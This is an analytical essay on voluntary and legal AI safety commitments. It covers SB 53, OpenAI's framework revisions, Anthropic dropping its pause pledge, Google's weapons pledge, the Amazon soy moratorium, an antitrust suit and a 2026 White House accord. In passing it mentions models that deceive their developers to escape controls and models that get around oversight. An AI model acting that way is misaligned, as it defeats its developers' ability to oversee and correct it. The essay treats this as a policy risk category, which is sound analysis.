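California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious safety incidents, and not mislead the public about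 catastrophic risk or its own compliance. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Only the attorney general can seek that penalty. Employees are the people most likely to know that a company has skipped a test. The Act protects those who report serious dangers and entitles them to monthly updates on the company's investigation.

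Lawmakers softened SB 53 before they passed it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody has alleged that the Hugging Face intrusion did. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. These limits may help explain why the cover of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53.

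The Act also leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. It lists topics to address, such as danger thresholds and outside assessments, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer must therefore have a framework and follow each clause while it remains in the text, but it can still remove an individual clause on its own.

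### The first dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety framework. The framework requires such models to have safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims the developer did not intend) before they are used at large scale inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards and so breaking SB 53.

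Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI responded by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous" and saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, but OpenAI conceded that the tests were indirect and that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

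The framework's list of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, which supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI can point to the next column, which explains why strong hacking skills are dangerous and describes a model bypassing OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading seems better, since most readers who wanted to know what OpenAI had to do would look at the list of requirements, but it isn't so clearly right that a judge would have to agree.

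Good faith would not necessarily excuse OpenAI, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not failure to follow a framework. But a developer has a lot of freedom if it can interpret an unclear clause in its own favour on the day it releases a model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the clause before releasing the model.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it seems to have taken no public action on the claim by early December. The Midas Project could not take the claim to court itself. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the Act requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

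Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a repeat violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million. In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they are meeting the binding AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show this another way. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

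### Why a lawyer might advise promising less

Business groups and the American Civil Liberties Union predicted that the Nike ruling would make companies much warier of joining public debates (Lobe, 2003). When Nike settled, it announced that it would not release its 2002 corporate responsibility report and would limit its public events and media appearances in California, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case*. This seemed to support the prediction, but Nike had an interest in showing that the ruling did harm. In 2005 it published a new report along with the names and addresses of more than 700 factories.

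An AI developer covered by SB 53 must publish a framework, but it can choose which of its promises to put in the document that the state enforces. On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53 and a public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

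| Clause | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous models | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified good enough safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but no clause halts its development |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers any agent that is a substantial advance in capability | Covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
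| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Harms it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with manipulation and loss of control as added categories |

The promises in the first three rows became weaker, and the first matters most. If OpenAI trained a model that could break into well-defended systems without human help, its older framework would require it to stop developing the model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. The newer one would let it continue if it judged the remaining risk acceptable, though it would have to justify that judgement in writing.

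The new document also has no equivalent of the clause in the Midas Project's complaint. OpenAI describes three tiers of hacking ability in nearly the same terms as before, but does not list required safeguards for each tier. If OpenAI released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog would find it harder to identify a safeguard that the company had left out.

None of this proves that legal risk caused the changes. A document that a company writes to comply with a law will follow that law, and OpenAI also had to satisfy the EU. OpenAI's promises were already cautious before SB 53 existed. In April 2025 AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Still, a careful lawyer would recommend splitting the promises between two documents, and OpenAI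 did so soon after somebody tried to enforce one of them.

The split may not protect OpenAI completely. The newer document says that the two frameworks together describe the company's practices, which an attorney general could cite to argue that SB 53 covers both. Deception law also applies to the older framework, so if OpenAI told the public that it halted development at a certain level but carried on, it would not matter which document contained the claim.

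### Is a smaller enforceable promise worth more?

One reply to these worries is that a modest, enforceable promise is better than a generous one that the company can break without penalty. Suppose Northmoor voluntarily promises ten safety measures but keeps only 40% of them when they become expensive. Its lawyers then cut the list to five enforceable measures, and it keeps 90% of those. The public now gets 4.5 measures on average instead of four, so the shorter list is slightly better.

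That calculation assumes that the measures are equally important, but the lawyers will probably cut the ones that could cost Northmoor most, such as a duty to stop training, and those may prevent the most harm. It also assumes that enforcement changes what Northmoor does, but a $1 million penalty is too small to stop it from skipping an expensive test. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the risk of bad publicity or of an injunction under a different law.

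OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a voluntary clause can matter. In August it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the Preparedness Framework requires a halt. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level. The enforceable framework contains no clause that would have required the pause.

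But OpenAI decided for itself how much work to pause, and it did so while several states were demanding answers about Hugging Face. When it reported the pause, it also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the levels at which the strictest clauses apply. The new version may be stricter, but nobody outside the company can require that.

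Enforceable promises therefore seem more valuable for routine duties that a company would otherwise let slip, such as publishing reports and running standard tests, but they are a poor substitute for a promise to stop. Ideally a company would keep both kinds of promise. The good-faith exception in SB 53 makes that less risky because a developer can describe its plans honestly without being penalized for every mistake.

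### Setting a legal minimum

A legislature can stop companies from promising too little by specifying part of what they must promise. The last row of the comparison between OpenAI's frameworks suggests that this works. OpenAI lowered its threshold for harm from thousands of deaths to 50, the number in SB 53. The EU code names manipulation and loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, and both appear in the new framework. OpenAI promised more where the rules set a number or named a risk, and less where they left the choice to the company.

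But a law that names a topic ensures only that a company addresses it. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. To set a real limit, lawmakers would have to specify what a developer must do at a given level of danger. That is hard because the best tests change every few months and a legislature may take years to update a statute. A regulator could revise the details faster, but it would need staff who understand the tests. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing any model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

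A legal minimum also helps the companies that are already careful, because their competitors have to bear the same costs. This may be one reason OpenAI supports common rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a shared baseline. The month before, OpenAI had proposed writing those states' rules into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A federal version of SB 53 would apply to developers in every state, but unless Congress added to it, each company could still decide when a model was too dangerous to keep training.

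## How concessions are weakened or withdrawn

For more than two years, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to stop training a model if the safeguards were not ready. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, and nobody outside it had the power to object.

Anthropic cited competition, but concessions weaken for other reasons too. Some are so vague that nobody can tell whether the company is keeping them. Others fail when politics change, when a competition authority objects, or when the company offers something else instead. A safeguard against one of these causes may be useless against another. For example, an auditor can catch a skipped test but can't stop a company from deleting its promise to test.

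### Promises nobody can check

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024.

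A research team turned the companies' commitments into 30 narrower questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company scored one point on a question if its own published documents showed that it had kept the commitment, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because the commitments were so loosely worded, and the whole team discussed those cases.

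The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the scores partly measure how little each company had to change.

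Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The next lowest average, 34%, was for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. Some high scores are misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and mostly got the points automatically.

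The study could score only what companies had chosen to publish, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Its scores therefore don't prove whether a company kept its promises. A company with excellent security may score zero because it has good reasons not to describe it. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

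The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so more than a year after most companies signed, the public could not tell which of them had kept their word. Without monitoring, companies can break commitments undetected, so they have little need to withdraw them.

### A rival that keeps going

Anthropic's promise was much easier to check. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. The table compares the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the last before the change, with the 2026 version.

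| Subject | Version of May 2025 | Version of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | "we will pause training until we have implemented" the required security | No general duty to pause, only a duty to delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Safeguards for more dangerous future models | Requirements for Anthropic, though it had not yet defined the higher ones | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
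| Plans for improvement | Broad standards to meet at each level | A roadmap of "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
| Reporting | Summaries of its assessments when it releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |
| Notice of changes | Publishes the new text before it takes effect | Publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect |

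The sentence about pausing concerned protections against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic had put those protections in place by 2026, but it gave up the implied promise to do the same at later, more dangerous levels.

Anthropic argued that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others carried on, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco, reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic announced the change on the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the defense secretary over the Pentagon's demands, but Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the two.

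Another reason, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Competition can lead a developer to break a promise to pause. Suppose a three-month pause would cost Northmoor, an invented developer, $20 million if its only rival also pauses, but $200 million if the rival carries on and takes its customers. Breaking the promise would cost Northmoor $60 million in lost trust, so it will pause only if the rival does. To ensure that it pauses, critics must either raise the cost of breaking the promise above $200 million or get the rival to pause too.

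Anthropic's critics replied that the company had let people believe the promise was firm. One wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, because it promises only to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, who said he had never believed in the policy.

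Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

That warning had broadened over time. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this to any case in which a rival was about to reach a danger level without equivalent safeguards. A footnote that few people seem to have noticed had therefore begun to weaken the promise 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

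Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and Williams and Freund think a company should be honest about its limits rather than leave in place a promise it would not keep. This defence is fair, but in making it they concede that the old promise was unlikely to hold when it mattered. They also see a loss, because Anthropic would have faced a scandal if it had released a model in breach of a promise to pause. It will attract much less attention if it publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying the release.

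The new policy does promise delay in two situations. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also hold back if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic's argument is about. Anthropic decides for itself whether either situation exists, and admits it will often lack the information to be sure.

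Later revisions restored some outside scrutiny. Anthropic (2026) lists an April change that lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. Another change states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which nobody had doubted. It does not create the obligation to pause that critics wanted.

### A pledge that outlived its politics

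Google's pledge on weapons came directly from staff pressure. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract, and that June it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

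On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained in a blog post that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which a company could keep while building many kinds of weapons.

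Competition was part of the reason. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to US defence agencies that November. But Google had rivals willing to work for the Pentagon in 2018 too, and still left Project Maven. The main change since then was political. Russia had invaded Ukraine, American politicians of both parties saw AI as a contest with China, and a government that wanted fewer limits on AI had taken office two weeks earlier.

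Google's staff had also lost influence. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In 2018 Google needed to reassure its engineers, but by 2025 it seems to have cared more about its standing with the U.S. government. Google combined two of the ways out available to a target by dropping the norm and changing the audience it answered to.

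Google's pledge lasted almost seven years, longer than many contracts. But Google did not owe it to anyone in particular, so the employees who had won it had no right to advance warning of its withdrawal and no way to keep it in place.

### When competitors keep a promise together

If a promise fails because rivals do not share it, the obvious solution is for all of them to make it at once. Soy traders in Brazil did this in 2006. After Greenpeace published an investigation linking the grain trader Cargill, and the chicken that McDonald's sold in Europe, to the clearing of the Amazon rainforest, McDonald's pressed its suppliers. That July, companies that bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed to the Amazon Soy Moratorium, promising not to buy soy from newly cleared land there.

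The soy agreement solved Northmoor's problem, because a trader that refused soy from cleared land did not lose the business to a competitor. Traders and environmental groups used satellite images to identify farms that broke the rule. Holly Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2015 that in the two years before the agreement, nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest, compared with about 1% by 2014. Government enforcement also improved in those years, so the agreement does not explain the whole decline. Soy kept replacing native vegetation in the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, which the agreement did not cover.

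Farmers complained that the traders were punishing them for land clearing that Brazilian law allowed. In August 2025 officials at Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered the traders to suspend the agreement while CADE investigated whether the traders were acting as an illegal cartel of buyers. CADE's tribunal then postponed the order until January 2026, and in November 2025 a Supreme Court judge froze the proceedings.

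From January 2026, Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-growing state, withdrew tax benefits from companies that joined agreements stricter than the country's environmental laws. That month, the association that represents the largest traders announced that it was leaving the soy moratorium. Competition law had put the agreement in doubt for months, but the companies left when staying became expensive, even though the agreement had worked for almost 20 years.

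AI developers now face a similar accusation. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the whole industry to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

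The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their complaint that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

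The evidence of an agreement looks much weaker than in Brazil. The soy traders had written rules, shared monitoring and a common list of farms to avoid, whereas the AI executives had expressed similar opinions in public. American courts usually require more than similar public statements to infer an agreement. But if the plaintiffs could prove one, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that the ban protected public safety.

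Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because company lawyers may advise executives not to discuss delays with competitors at all. If so, a developer's remaining safe options are to slow down alone, which Anthropic says would not help, or to ask the government to slow everyone down.

### Supporting a cause instead of accepting a duty

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that development, and the lawsuit now cites those words as early evidence of coordination.

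A developer can respond to criticism by endorsing a broad cause of this kind instead of accepting a duty of its own. The staff who opposed Project Maven asked Google to leave a contract, so the company had to either leave or visibly refuse. The signatories of the 2026 letter may well be right that only governments can solve the problem, but they asked for something no employer could deliver, so a company did not have to refuse and could welcome the letter without changing anything.

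The executives' calls in September went further, because they concerned what their own companies should do. But Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law from the government so that developers could talk about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning.

On 29 September Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia met President Trump at the White House and signed a one-page accord with him. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies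 were already doing some of this or had promised to.

Several signatories had called for a slower pace of AI development seventeen days before they signed the accord, but the accord is about audits and does not slow anything down. Trump said on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth. Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

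Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Musk called it "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies grading only their own.

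Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a stricter test of accountability, which requires an overseer to be able to see what a company does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. Rost compared six systems of AI governance and rated voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest in design, though the ratings are Rost's alone. Under the accord, the overseer that receives the auditor's report is a committee of the company's own board.

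Critics can still make some use of the document. Unlike the 2023 commitments, it names two things outsiders can look for: an outside auditor and a board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes a passage in which the companies declared that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it. If one of them still had no auditor a year later, an attorney general could ask whether that statement had misled the public. But the accord sets no deadline, so the company could reply that it was still looking.

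Some critics see the calls for regulation as *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports the charge that the accord is a "moat", because large developers can afford audits and paperwork that would overwhelm a company with 40 employees. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the same charge against Amodei's more detailed plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

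Developers reply that one company cannot slow down alone. Both sides may be right, since a rule can solve a real problem and also protect the companies that proposed it. Whether it protects them depends mostly on how lawmakers write it. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for the largest developers, so small companies avoid most of the cost. Amodei's waiting period would also burden the companies with the strongest models most. It would be a binding concession if Congress enacted it, so it is hard to dismiss as a substitute for one, but until then Anthropic has no obligation to follow it.

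Competition also constrains developers less than they sometimes suggest. The day before the accord, OpenAI held back a model that had failed its safety tests, and Altman said that pacing its progress included "sometimes not training a model". A large developer can evidently survive a short delay, although this is little evidence that it could survive a year-long pause. Many of the measures that critics want would not slow a company down much. A developer can publish an auditor's findings or give notice before it changes its policy, whatever its rivals do, so competition is a poor reason to wait for the government before doing these things.

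### Matching the protection to the cause

Outside audits are the best answer to vague promises, provided that the promise states what would count as keeping it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment, for example six months after making it. The auditor also has to be free to criticise the company publicly. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a reasonable model, because they exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and let reviewers publish their criticisms. Their main weakness is that the policy requires a review only when a report on a highly capable model omits important information or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

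Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause, so an audit would not have prevented the withdrawal. To protect such promises from competitive pressure, critics need commitments that bind rivals too. A company can promise to pause if its competitors do, but this works only if each can check what the others are doing, so it also depends on outside inspection. Alternatively, an attorney general could negotiate the same terms with each developer separately. That would carry less legal risk than an agreement among the developers, because each would be making its promise to the state.

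If developers have to deal with one another directly, they may need an antitrust exemption. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, private plaintiffs still could, including the four subscribers in California. Congress can protect companies from private suits as well, and the Defense Production Act already gives them a defence for some voluntary agreements sponsored by the government. An exemption should cover only specified subjects, such as how long to delay a dangerous model, and an official should attend the talks. Otherwise companies could use safety talks to discuss prices or divide up customers.

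Such an exemption should have a *sunset clause*, which ends it on a set date unless Congress renews it, so that companies would have to show that their talks had produced something. An expiry date is more dangerous for a promise won by campaigners, as the unions in Bangladesh found.

A *notice clause* requires a company to announce a change before it takes effect, which gives opponents time to act. Google removed its weapons pledge before announcing the change, and Anthropic's current policy allows a change to take effect on the day it is published. With 90 days' notice, Google's staff could have organised, and customers could have asked for the old terms in their contracts. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice of certain changes. That period is short, but the attorney general can take the company to court, and where nobody can do that, notice only gives people more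 time to object.

A statute protects a concession best against political change, because a company cannot repeal it on its own. It also binds competitors, so they don't have to agree among themselves. But legislators respond to the same changes of mood as companies, and they can use the law to undermine a promise as well as to support it. Mato Grosso still allowed soy traders to protect the forest, but imposed a financial penalty on those that did more than the law required. Within weeks, the largest traders had abandoned their commitment.
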